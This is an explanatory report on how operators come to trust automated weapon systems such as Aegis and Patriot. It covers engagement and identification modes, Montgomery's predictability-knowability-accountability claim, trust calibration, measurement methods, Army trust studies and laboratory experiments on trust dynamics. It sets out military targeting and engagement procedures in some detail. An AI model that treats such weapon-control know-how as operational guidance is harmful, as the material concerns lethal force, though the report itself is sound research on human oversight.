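# Human trust in automated weapon systems after long operational experience: predictability, knowability and accountability

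## The weapons, how they are operated, and the claim about trust

An automated weapon system is a weapon that can carry out some or all of the steps from detecting a target to firing on it without human input at each step. Two of the longest-serving examples are the American systems Aegis and Patriot. Aegis, which links radar, computers and missiles aboard US Navy cruisers and destroyers, entered service in 1983. Patriot, the US Army's truck-mounted air defence missile system, followed in the mid-1980s. Both defend against aircraft and missiles that can arrive too fast for a crew to deal with by hand. A missile flying at three times the speed of sound covers about a kilometre a second, so if the radar first picks it up 30 kilometres away, the crew has about half a minute to notice it and shoot it down.

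The operators of such a weapon (the people who run or supervise it, including the commander who authorises its use) have to decide how much of that half-minute to hand over to the computers. Their decision depends partly on orders and partly on trust, which is an operator's attitude that the system will do what is needed when the operator is uncertain and could be harmed. Operators have trusted these systems both too much and too little. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. In 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, although the ship's computers had identified it correctly.

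### From radar contact to launch

The crew of an Aegis ship starts preparing to handle contacts before the ship leaves port. In *Trust in the Machine*, US Navy commander Christi Montgomery (2019) describes how the crew first collects the characteristics of the threats it is likely to meet in a region. It then enters doctrine statements, which are if-then rules that determine how the system identifies or engages what the radar finds. For instance, a statement might mark an aircraft as hostile if it flies towards the ship above a certain speed and below a certain height and does not answer a radio query. The crew should update the rules when the ship moves to another region. So when the computers later act within a few seconds, they follow rules that sailors entered in calmer conditions.

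The Aegis radar steers its beams electronically from flat, fixed panels and can follow more than a hundred objects at once. For each object, the computers open a track, which is a record of its position, speed and assigned identity. Turbulent air and a cluttered coastline can make a radar register false objects or miss real ones, so an operator watches the picture and can delete tracks that look false.

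The computers next identify the track by comparing it with the doctrine statements on five counts: its position, its movement, whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater, any identity already assigned to it, and its response to IFF (identification friend or foe, a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code). A military code, together with a fitting speed and height, suggests an American military aircraft.

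Meanwhile, several sailors in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew directs combat, work on the same track. One sends IFF queries and, on orders, radios a warning to the aircraft. Another compares the aircraft's radar emissions with those of known types. On a ship that runs the air defence of a carrier group, the officer who coordinates air warfare can send a fighter to look at it. Any of them may find reason to change the identity that the computers assigned.

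If the track still looks hostile, the system calculates a firing solution and selects a weapon. It could then launch by itself, but in US Navy practice, crews write a pause for human permission into the doctrine statements. A keyed Fire Inhibit Switch can also disable the missile launchers. By custom, the commanding officer decides whether to fire and may delegate some of the responsibility to a tactical action officer.

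A Patriot battery goes through nearly the same steps as an Aegis ship, but two people do the work that the ship divides among a roomful of specialists. According to the Department of the Army's field manual *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), the crew works in the engagement control station, a shelter on a five-ton truck and the only part of the battery with a crew during an air battle. An officer and an enlisted operator sit at two consoles, whose displays draw on the same radar and computer, and a third soldier handles communications. They control up to eight launchers with four missiles each. The battery's equipment can sort tracks into six classes (four kinds of friend, unknown and hostile), prioritize targets, launch, guide the missile to the intercept and record the result. A battalion post coordinates up to six batteries by data link and voice.

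### The operating modes

Two settings, one for identification and one for engagement, determine how much of this the computers do alone. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the two weapons and finds close counterparts.

| Mode | Aegis | Patriot | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|
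| Manual identification | Computers show the track; no identity until the crew assigns one | Same | Weighs location, speed, IFF reply and electronic emissions, then assigns an identity |
| Automatic identification | Three kinds of doctrine, which the crew can switch on separately: send IFF queries, assign identities, drop false tracks | Computer assigns identities | Checks and corrects |
| Semi-automatic engagement | "Auto SM" doctrine (for Standard Missile): computers pick out threats and alert the crew | Computer picks out threats and ranks them | Authorises each engagement |
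| Automatic engagement | "Auto-Special" doctrine: system fires on threats that meet set parameters | Same | Can halt an engagement |

Writers on the subject often call semi-automatic mode "human in the loop" and automatic mode "human on the loop". If the operator does nothing, the system launches a missile in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode. Distraction, confusion or a slow display therefore makes it more likely that an attack gets through in semi-automatic mode, and that the system launches a missile nobody wanted in automatic mode.

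The identification setting matters as much. When identification is automatic and engagement is semi-automatic, a person approves every shot, but the system has already labelled the track as hostile. The approval adds little unless the operator has time and another source of information. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 friendly fire incidents (mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces), Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the engagement of a misidentified track. Montgomery, by contrast, describes Patriot's use in that war as automatic.

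The comparison in the table uses public documents from 1987 to 2003. These dates fit the period of the incidents, but the details may have changed on today's ships and batteries.

The engagement mode also does not show whether a crew trusts its system. Under the Department of the Army manual, Patriot operators are to select the mode according to their unit's standing procedures, and Army guidance of 2002 made automatic engagement the default. Navy doctrine and training tend to favour decisions by people. A crew in automatic mode relies on the system by letting it act, whether or not the operators trust it.

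### Other systems, old and new

Besides Aegis and Patriot, automated weapons with long service records include Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 to fire at missiles in the last seconds before they hit a ship, and Iron Dome, which Israel has used against rockets since 2011.

Weapons of the Aegis and Patriot generation follow rules that people wrote, so the same input produces the same output and engineers can, in principle, trace why. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants a legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to kill, contrasted these systems with weapons and targeting tools that use machine learning. Such software derives its decision rules from training examples, and its designers often cannot read those rules. Its accuracy can drop without warning when conditions differ from the training data, as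 when a model trained on overhead images of Houston has to interpret a landscape in Russia or Germany.

Many of these newer tools do not fire anything. Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017, picks out objects of interest in drone footage, and people decide what to do about them. Like Patriot operators in semi-automatic mode, its users must still decide whether to accept an identification they may have no time to check.

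### Montgomery's claim

Montgomery wanted to explain why the Navy holds Aegis back from doing what it was built to do. She attributes this to a lack of trust, and says that trust in such systems is "a product of predictability, knowability, morality, and accountability". She adds that all four vary across the spectrum from peace to war.

Predictability is how well an operator can tell in advance what the system will do in a given situation. Knowability is how much an operator can find out about how the system reaches its outputs and where it fails. Accountability means having to answer for an outcome to someone who can impose consequences. Morality is the least precisely defined of the four terms. Montgomery uses it for the standards by which people judge a decision to kill, and cites experiments in which people held robots to different standards from those they applied to humans.

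The safer reading of "product" is that each factor contributes something to trust, since Montgomery gives no formula and writes in her chapter headings of trust "as a function of" the factors. If "product" were meant literally, trust would vanish whenever one factor fell to zero.

It is also unclear whether the level of each factor changes between peace and war, or the weight that operators give it. The level may change because the same system may be harder to predict in a sky crowded with friendly aircraft than over an empty sea. The weight may change because a crew under attack may worry less about who will answer for a mistake. These two claims would need different evidence. Montgomery argues that the services teach people to trust human judgement in peacetime and the machine in war, with the grey zone (hostile confrontation between states that stays below open war) as the hard case in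 between. That argument depends mostly on a change in weight.

Montgomery's evidence consists of two weapon systems, a handful of incidents and some interviews. The paper was coursework for a Naval War College certificate in ethics and emerging military technology, so its small scale is to be expected, but the interviews cover only Aegis. She names one interviewee, Commander Joe McGettigan, a former air defence instructor who had also served as combat systems officer on an Aegis destroyer. She does not say how many others she interviewed or what she asked.

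Two themes came out of these conversations: the decision to use lethal force belongs to the commanding officer, and operators did not trust Aegis to perform well enough in automatic mode, though nobody had defined "well enough." Interviewees said a captain would allow that mode only if the ship and crew were in mortal danger. This is the only interview evidence for a shift between peace and war, and it is a prediction rather than an account of what any captain did.

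For Patriot, Montgomery relies on a 2005 summary report by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, and on press accounts, including one by a reporter who travelled with a Patriot unit. The paper also draws on published work about other machines, such as Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider's survey of more than 400 US air controllers and observers, most of whom preferred crewed aircraft to drones for close air support. This work is useful background but not evidence about people who had spent years with an automated weapon system.

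A bigger problem is that the comparison sets an Army weapon in a war against a Navy weapon that Montgomery discusses mainly in peacetime and grey-zone settings. The service, the range of threats, the experience of the crews and the political consequences of a stray missile also differ, so any of them could explain why the Army let the machine fire and the Navy did not. Montgomery notes that the Navy has used Aegis in war and still kept a person in the loop, which she attributes to the authority and responsibility that naval law and custom give the captain. If that is right, going to war changed Navy practice less than one would expect from her theory. Kahn and colleagues looked at the same two weapons and attributed the contrast to doctrine, training and procedure, without relying on the four factors.

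Montgomery limited the argument to narrow AI because general AI seemed far off and beyond the hardware of the day. That premise has also dated. By early 2026, according to press reports that ARI cites, the US military was using Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude within Maven in the war with Iran.

Testing the claim would take several things the paper lacks. Researchers would have to measure trust separately from the mode a crew uses, since orders often fix the mode. They would have to change one factor while holding the others constant, for example by teaching one group of operators how their doctrine statements interact while the system behaves identically for everyone. They would need comparable crews working under peacetime, grey-zone and wartime rules, which in practice means using simulators, although operators in a simulator know their lives are not at risk. Researchers would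 also have to include the many engagements that went as they should, because disasters alone cannot show how often the same level of trust did no harm.

The strongest evidence against Montgomery would be a finding that trust changed with something else, such as workload or operators' confidence in their own judgement, while the four factors stayed constant.

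## Trust, reliance and confidence

To measure trust separately from the mode a crew uses, researchers need a definition of trust that doesn't depend on the mode. Human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines, often uses the definition in John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in automation* (2004), where trust is the attitude that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals. Trust also requires uncertainty and exposure to harm. An operator who knew exactly what a weapon would do would not need to trust it, and an analyst ashore can have opinions about Aegis but, without being exposed to its mistakes, does not trust it in this sense.

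Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, following a model by the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behaviour. An Aegis operator might believe that the system rarely mistakes an airliner for a missile, feel comfortable leaving identification to it (trust), plan to switch on automatic identification when the screen fills up, and then do so (reliance). Any of these steps may not lead to the next, because the operator is too busy to change the setting, thinks she can do the job better herself, or has orders against it. Some researchers instead define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the act of relying. Lee and See avoid those definitions because they make it easy to mistake the effects of workload or self-confidence for effects of trust.

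Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and means how well it does the job. In *Trust equals less death* (Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard, 2024), an interview study of ten people working in or with British defence, one analyst pointed out that you can distrust a system and still acknowledge that it is trustworthy.

"Confidence" is harder to define because writers use it in three ways. The first is confidence in the system. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) defines trust itself as confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions and its ability to do its tasks. It is more useful to keep "confidence" for a person's estimate of how likely the system is to get something right, since a person can make that estimate with nothing at stake. The second use is self-confidence, the operator's estimate of her own ability. The third is the confidence score that many AI tools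 attach to each output, such as "vehicle, 80 per cent", which describes the software's calculation rather than a person's attitude.

### When trust and reliance come apart

Suppose a Patriot operator doubts that her battery can reliably tell friendly aircraft from missiles. A track labelled hostile is twenty seconds away, and the battery is in automatic mode. She has no second source to check the label against, so she lets the battery fire. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard note that much defence work leaves no time for a user to wonder "do I trust this to work?"

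An operator who could have stopped the battery but let it fire does not necessarily trust it, because her choice also depends on what she stands to lose. If she thinks a missile getting through would be as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, she should let the battery fire whenever she thinks the label is more likely right than wrong. It would then make sense for her to rely on a weapon that was right 55 per cent of the time, though few people would say they trusted such a weapon.

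Suppose an officer on an Aegis ship has watched the system perform well for years and trusts it enough to leave it in automatic mode, but gives permission for every launch because the captain's orders require it. The ship's logs would look just like those of a crew that distrusted the system. This makes the Navy's caution weaker evidence of distrust among its sailors, so that part of Montgomery's argument depends mostly on her interviews. Lee and See add that trust tends to matter less in stable organisations run by hierarchy and procedure, because rules settle decisions that would otherwise depend on trust. This describes a warship on routine patrol well, but not one under a kind of attack that its procedures don't cover.

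Even under strict orders, trust may affect smaller choices, such as how often an operator checks a label against other evidence or how quickly she cancels an engagement. Lee and See point out that reliance is often a matter of degree. Researchers studying how trust affects behaviour should therefore look more at these choices than at the system's operating mode.

### Calibration

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See plot the operator's trust against the system's capability, with calibrated trust on the diagonal, overtrust above it and undertrust below. Overtrust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to notice that the navigation system had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Undertrust leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers.

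A single level of trust for a whole weapon is too coarse. Suppose a system correctly identifies 98 of 100 ballistic missiles but only 80 of 100 aircraft. An operator who expects it to be right 90 per cent of the time for both kinds of target undertrusts it against missiles and overtrusts it against aircraft. Trust should differ between a system's functions and modes, which Lee and See call functional specificity. It should also change with conditions, for instance when the ship nears a cluttered coast (temporal specificity), and the change should be large enough to reflect the change in capability. If capability falls from 98 to 50 per cent and the operator's trust drops only from 90 to 85, her trust has poor resolution.

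According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), trust researchers have traditionally considered trust calibrated only when the system's trustworthiness causes it, not when the two match by luck. An operator who trusts every machine at 90 per cent has uncalibrated trust even in a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time, because her trust would stay the same if the machine got worse.

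Calibrated trust does not guarantee a good outcome. An operator who correctly expects one error in fifty may still rely on the system in the case where it errs. The true capability of weapons seldom used in combat is also hard to know, so the operator, her commander and the researcher may all lack a standard for judging her trust.

### Where an operator's trust comes from

Hoff and Bashir's later review, also called *Trust in automation* (2015), covered 127 experimental studies from 2002 to 2013 and sorted the variation in trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust varies with circumstances such as workload, danger and the operator's state of mind. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system, including its reputation and their own experience with it.

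People vary a great deal in their disposition to trust machines, though findings conflict on how nationalities compare. Konaev and colleagues cite a global survey of 18,000 adults in which 70 per cent of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, against 25 per cent of Americans. They also cite earlier research in which Americans had the most positive attitudes to robots. A trusting disposition does not necessarily make someone a careless operator. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4 per cent of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers caught 18.7 per cent.

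The learned layer of trust probably matters most for crews with years of experience on Aegis or Patriot, and it can grow or shrink with use. Montgomery's shift between peace and war belongs mainly to the situational layer, so a test of it would ideally follow the same operators from one to the other.

Lee and See also divide the information on which people base their trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does and how reliably, which is close to Montgomery's predictability. Process is how the system works, which is close to her knowability. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether the crew is using it as the designers intended. Accountability doesn't fit obviously into any of these categories, since it describes the operator's position more than the machine. It may instead affect the later decision to rely on the system. A captain who will be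 held accountable for mistakenly shooting down an airliner can trust Aegis as much as anyone and still demand more certainty before letting it fire.

### Can soldiers trust an autonomous weapon?

Heather Roff and David Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that the kind of trust soldiers have in their equipment will not be enough for autonomous weapons. They have in mind machines that choose targets without an operator, adapt to changes in context and make their own plans. In slides for a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they place such machines in the near future.

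1. One kind of trust depends only on predictability and reliability. The slides call it "thin" trust. It is enough for a rifle or a truck, because the soldier needs to know only what the thing will do.
2. Thin trust works in familiar contexts. War keeps producing new ones, and training cannot cover them all.
3. A weapon that adapts and plans will behave in new ways, sometimes even in familiar contexts. Soldiers will therefore be unable to predict it well enough for thin trust.
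4. When soldiers cannot predict what a comrade will do, they can still trust him if they understand his values, beliefs and dispositions. This "thick" trust rests on knowing why he acts.
5. Soldiers would therefore need something like thick trust in an autonomous weapon.
6. The ways in which armed forces now buy weapons, train with them and deploy them do not build such trust.

Oddly, more autonomy therefore leads to less trust, at least in the near future. Roff and Danks suggest three remedies, which an army could combine. A specialist could act as the weapon's handler, as soldiers do with military dogs. The weapon could train with the whole unit, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. The armed forces could also change how they develop and buy weapons, so that everyone involved understands them. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) also discusses humans as handlers for autonomous, opaque AI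 systems.

The third premise is the most open to dispute, because a machine can be unpredictable in ways that hardly matter. In an interview with the magazine Increment, *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks imagines ordering a robot to clear a room of hostile forces. He would not know in advance what path it would take or whom it would consider hostile. Uncertainty about whom it will attack destroys thin trust, but uncertainty about its path need not, as long as the robot reliably attacks the right people.

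Commanders can also limit where, when and against what a weapon operates until thin trust is enough. Aegis crews already do something similar when they write doctrine statements for a region. This relies more on control than on trust. In *Reconciling Trust and Control*, McFarland observes that developers tend to speak of trust, which accepts some uncertainty about what the AI will do, while lawyers usually speak of control. But these limits reduce the weapon's flexibility, which is much of the reason for building an adaptive weapon.

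The fourth premise is also in tension with the remedies. According to the slides, human concepts such as beliefs and desires may not apply to these machines, particularly ones that learn. If so, the machine may have no values for a handler to understand. She can still learn its dispositions, such as what it tends to treat as a threat, when it is slow to act, and which situations lead it to make mistakes. This is a richer form of prediction and seems to be enough for dog handlers, but it falls short of the understanding of values that the argument requires.

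The argument applies only partly to older weapons such as Aegis and Patriot. These systems do not form their own plans, so thin trust should in principle be enough. If their crews still failed to predict them, the cause was something other than autonomy in Roff and Danks's sense.

### Trust in the machine or in the people behind it

Another response is that people can rely on a machine but cannot trust it. On this view, a soldier can rely on a missile battery as she relies on a bridge, but she can trust only the people responsible for the battery, such as the engineers who built it, the testers who passed it and the commanders who ordered its use, because only people can make and break promises. She would hardly feel betrayed by a bridge that collapsed, though she might feel betrayed by its builders.

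A 23-year veteran of the air force told Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard, "I trust something because I'm told to." They found such unquestioning trust mainly among junior people in land forces, while pilots more often wanted to keep control themselves. Lee and See similarly write that people trust engineers largely because of the education and regulation behind the profession.

The human-factors definition of trust requires only that someone expects help from a machine while exposed to harm if it fails, so it can apply to a machine that has no motives and makes no promises. *Trust in AI*, a paper from the defence think tank RUSI, likewise defines trust in AI by expectations, without reference to intention or morality in the machine. Trust in institutions also cannot explain why operators trust one part of a weapon and distrust another. Montgomery's interviewees doubted Aegis in automatic mode,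 although the same Navy backed its other modes. Lee and See report that general and specific trust are not reliably related, and that trust in a supervisor depends on different things from trust in an organisation.

The objection is right about betrayal and promises, but wrong if it means that operators have no attitude towards the machine itself. Both kinds of trust matter in practice. A new operator has seen little of what the weapon does and must rely mostly on what other people tell her, so a careless test report can mislead her before she first fires it. RUSI argues that better data and clearer outputs will not produce the right level of trust without changes in command structures, culture and leadership. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) adds the public's trust in the armed forces and allies' trust in each other's technology.

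### Measuring trust

Researchers measure trust through questionnaires, behaviour or physiological signals. Questionnaires ask people to rate statements about a system. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), for example, used a 14-item scale designed for repeated use to track changes in trust during the experiment. Behavioural studies count how often people accept a system's advice or let it act. Physiological studies may record brain activity, facial expressions, gaze, heart rate or skin temperature.

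These measures often disagree, partly because they measure different links in Lee and See's chain. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of how people judge AI-written explanations, separately measured whether participants flagged errors in the reasoning, whether they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements. A person could accept the verdict, miss the error and still report little trust. The paper cites earlier findings that self-reported trust does not reliably predict behaviour.

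Each method also has a weakness. A questionnaire captures what someone is able and willing to say, and a sergeant may hesitate to criticise a weapon his commander likes. Behaviour reflects orders and time pressure as well as trust, so a Patriot crew that never interrupts automatic mode would appear to trust it completely if trust were measured by counting accepted engagements. A racing heart may be a sign of distrust in the system or a reaction to an incoming missile. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), behavioural and physiological signals helped reveal differences between the trust people reported and their less conscious responses. However, reading health information is very different from combat, and a difference between two measures does not show which is more accurate.

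The choice of instrument also adds noise to measurements of trust. A review of research on trust in robots, *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), found that only 20.6 per cent of the studies used validated tools and 23.5 per cent combined several kinds of measure. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* points out that researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as different concepts but measure them in largely the same way, typically by changing how trustworthy a tool is and observing how much people rely on it. This method cannot distinguish the two operators described earlier from people whose reliance does follow their trust.

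### CaTE's studies with US soldiers

In 2021, Konaev and colleagues found that few US military research programmes on autonomy or AI studied trust directly. Most tried to build trust into the system through features such as transparency and reliability. In 2023, the Department of Defense and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to develop standards and measures. According to the university's announcement, *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, there were no established standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI. Some of CaTE's work concerns the systems rather than their users. For example, *CaTE Data Curation for Trustworthy AI* (Clemens-Sewall, Cervantes and colleagues, 2025) gives guidance on preparing data.

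*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes six events in which an Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey worked with 114 soldiers, most of them infantry. The main weapons were an armed drone and an armed four-legged robot.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did | When they answered trust questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned two attacks, first without robots and then with those expected by 2030 and 2040 | After each scenario |
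| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled four drone systems, watched live fire and heard explanations of failures | After each demonstration |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used simulated versions of both weapons | After the simulation |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Used new systems with simulated munitions for three weeks; 11 of them operated the armed drone | Before and after training, then after platoon and company missions |
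| Engineering integration | 23 | Used the four-legged robot and AI planning tools in platoon exercises | Before and after training, then after the exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | 18 dropped training rounds from the drone; 6 trained with the armed robot | Before and after training, then after use |

The researchers wrote a new questionnaire because existing scales came mostly from civilians or from young military personnel with little operational experience. It asked soldiers to choose between the AI and a "battle buddy" for tasks such as providing covering fire, avoiding friendly fire and carrying out orders to kill. The team also recorded soldiers as they planned missions, used the weapons and reviewed the results.

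Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version of their questionnaire might not be a clear measure of trust. They ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions, called factors, that people answer in similar ways. If the questionnaire measured trust, the factors should have resembled recognisable parts of trust. Two did so fairly well. One covered whether the device followed the mission plan and functioned, and the other whether it seemed negligent or dangerous. The third compared the device with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust but ran in the opposite direction, which the researchers could not readily explain. They suspected that some items were confusing or combined two questions. The analysis also used only 67 participants from three events, a small sample for a stable result. When Mezzacappa (2025) presented the work in *Human Systems Integration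 for Human Machine Integrated Formations*, the slides listed only the first two factors.

The live-fire event came closest to testing calibration. The researchers assigned soldiers to three groups whose drones performed with different levels of success, so they could have checked whether trust followed performance. The exercise stopped when all three drones had broken. The armed robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six operators managed to adjust the sights and complete a round of practice. Mezzacappa and colleagues call the drone breakdowns an important data point on trust, but they give no trust scores for the groups and were still collecting and analysing data when they published.

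The laboratory published further results from the opinion surveys that it ran between December 2023 and September 2024 in *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). In one survey, 22 soldiers wanted an AI's confidence score to be at least 60 per cent before they acted on it, and the average minimum was between 70 and 80. In written answers to a separate questionnaire, respondents asked for at least 90 per cent accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted no risk of friendly fire. A confidence score for a single decision is comparable to a long-run accuracy rate only if the scores are calibrated, so that about 80 of every 100 identifications scored at 80 per cent are correct. The researchers urge caution because so few people answered.

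The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises on testing during development, describes its models and measures for teams of people and autonomous systems as not yet "comprehensive or mature". CaTE's force-on-force exercise followed one platoon's trust from before training to the final mission, but it lasted three weeks. Even a full analysis of its results could show only how trust in a new weapon begins, whereas some Aegis and Patriot operators have spent much of their careers with the same system.

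## How trust changes with experience

Most experiments on how trust changes last a few hours or days, shorter than even CaTE's three-week exercise. They can still show what makes trust rise and fall, and by how much. There is less evidence about how trust changes over years, and most of it comes from US Air Force pilots.

### The pasteurisation experiments

The founding experiments used a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. John Lee and Neville Moray ran the first in 1992, as described in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021). Participants operated two pumps and a heater, each of which could work automatically or by hand. Over three days, they completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked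 and fell sharply at each fault.

Lee's dissertation of the same year, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reported four experiments with the plant. A fault affected trust over several trials. A model that combined trust with self-confidence and individual biases accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variation in how much people used the automatic controllers, which trust alone did not explain. Broadly, people left a task to the machine when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves. An operator can therefore come to rely more on a machine because she has become less confident in her own skill, even if the machine has not improved.

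Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray (1996) ran two experiments with a simulated plant. Trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even a flaw that did not affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust in one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to other components. With a few exceptions, trust changed very little with experience.

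Muir had expected the basis of trust to change as people got to know a machine. They would first judge whether its actions were consistent (predictability), then whether they could rely on it as a whole (dependability), and finally whether it would cope with situations they had not yet seen (faith). The experiments suggested the reverse order, with faith first and predictability last. If so, predictability, Montgomery's first factor, would matter most to experienced crews and least to new ones.

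Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, reprogrammed the plant and repeated the experiment with 12 male students in Japan, but did not replicate the 1996 finding. Dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. An experiment this small cannot settle how the basis of trust develops, but it is reason enough not to base a theory of experienced operators on the 1996 result.

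The evidence on whether trust recovers is also mixed. In Lee and Moray's experiment, trust did not return to its earlier level after a fault, but in Jieun Lee's experiments it recovered once the machine ran without errors. She also cites a 2019 study of automated driving in which trust dipped just after the car asked the driver to take over, then continued to rise. The results may differ partly because the studies varied in how serious the fault was, when it occurred and how much people knew about it beforehand.

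### Gains, losses and apologies

Those early experiments included only one or two faults per person. Yang and colleagues studied how trust changes when a machine errs often. They showed 75 people a series of pictures and then tested them 40 times on which of two pictures they had seen before. Each person chose a picture, received advice from an automated aid, made a final choice and learned whether that choice was right. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group. After every trial, participants rated their trust in the aid on a line, and the researchers converted each rating to a score from 0 to 100.

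| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

One piece of wrong advice lowered trust about as much as three pieces of correct advice raised it. By the last trial, average trust was 57 in the group with the least reliable aid, 74 in the middle group and 82 in the group with the most reliable aid, so people learned to tell a better aid from a worse one.

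Trust also changed with the person's own performance. Correct advice raised it more when the person had first chosen the wrong picture. Wrong advice lowered it by 5.0 points when it led someone to abandon a right answer, but by 3.7 points when the person ignored it and answered correctly, although the aid had made the same mistake in both cases. This is modest evidence against explaining trust by Montgomery's four factors alone, since the aid was as predictable and as easy to understand when people did well as when they did badly. It suggests that a weapon crew will lose less trust after a misidentification that an officer catches in time than after one that leads to a launch, although both reveal the same fault.

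Another recent experiment, *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, tested whether a robot could regain trust by apologising. The robot delivered materials successfully, then made a planned error and apologised with a sad face. Average trust fell from 76.5 to 57.0 after the error and rose to 65.6 after the apology, recovering 44 per cent of the loss. In a second task, trust fell by 20.1 points and the apology recovered 38 per cent of the loss. An apology that restores trust when the robot has not become more reliable can just as easily produce overtrust, so armed forces should be wary of using the technique.

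*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) sets up a comparison of ways a robot can respond after failing to deliver medicine: apologising and promising to do better, giving a short or long explanation, or denying the failure. According to *When Robots Say No* (2025), findings conflict on which strategy works best, and relatively few studies measure trust during a mission rather than before and after it.

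PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes an experiment in a more military setting, in which fighter pilots worked with several drones, one of them unreliable. The pilots' distrust of the unreliable drone did not spread to the others, though they had to put in more mental effort. This agrees with Muir and Moray's result for separate components. Joseph Lyons, one of the researchers, cautioned that a single study needs replication.

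### How much should one failure matter?

It is tempting to conclude that people overreact to failures. To check this, compare their ratings with those of an ideal learner. Suppose an operator starts with no idea how often a system is right, so that every success rate between 0 and 100 per cent seems equally likely to her (a uniform prior). After *s* successes and *f* failures, Bayes' rule gives an expected success rate of

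(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2).

A hundred successes in a row give 101/102, or 0.990. One failure then lowers it to 101/103, or 0.981. The drop is less than one percentage point, far smaller than the 4 or 5 points in the picture experiment or the 20 points in the robot experiment.

However, people in those experiments had much shorter records to learn from. Someone who has seen the robot succeed once should expect a success rate of 2/3, and one failure should lower this to 1/2, a drop of 17 points. Someone who has seen an aid give correct advice 16 times out of 20 should expect a rate of 77 per cent. Another correct answer should raise this by 1.0 point and a wrong one should lower it by 3.4. These figures are close to what Yang and colleagues found. Losing trust faster than one gains it is therefore not necessarily a bias, because when a machine is usually right, another success gives people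 little new information.

The comparison is rough, because a trust rating is not an estimate of probability. The formula implies that a failure should outweigh a success by about two to one for an aid that is right 70 per cent of the time, and by nine to one at 90 per cent, but the sizes of the changes in trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The formula also cannot explain why the same mistake by the aid reduced trust less when the person got the answer right anyway.

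The formula also assumes that the success rate never changes. A pump that fails on trial 26 may have broken, in which case the first 25 trials are weak evidence of how it will perform next. An Aegis officer who sees a strange identification just after a software update has a similar reason to discount the system's record. It is reasonable for her to trust the system much less until she knows whether the error was a rare accident or a sign that something has changed.

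Operators with long experience should react less to an isolated error than newcomers, unless they have reason to think the system or its surroundings have changed. Experiments with 40 or 60 trials are too short to test this.

### Complacency and loss of skill

Both sets of pasteurisation experiments found that people monitored automation less when they trusted it more. This is sensible up to a point, but it becomes complacency when they check less than the risk warrants. If a system mislabels one track in a thousand and checking a label against another source takes half a minute, an operator with other work to do will spend more than eight hours checking for each error she finds. On a warship, however, the mislabelled track could be an airliner, so the harm from missing the error may justify the eight hours.

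Excessive trust contributes to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system, or to miss what it misses, despite available evidence that the system is wrong. An operator makes an error of commission if she approves an attack on a friendly aircraft that the system has labelled hostile, although the aircraft's height and speed suggest otherwise. She makes an error of omission if she fails to notice a missile because the system gave no alert.

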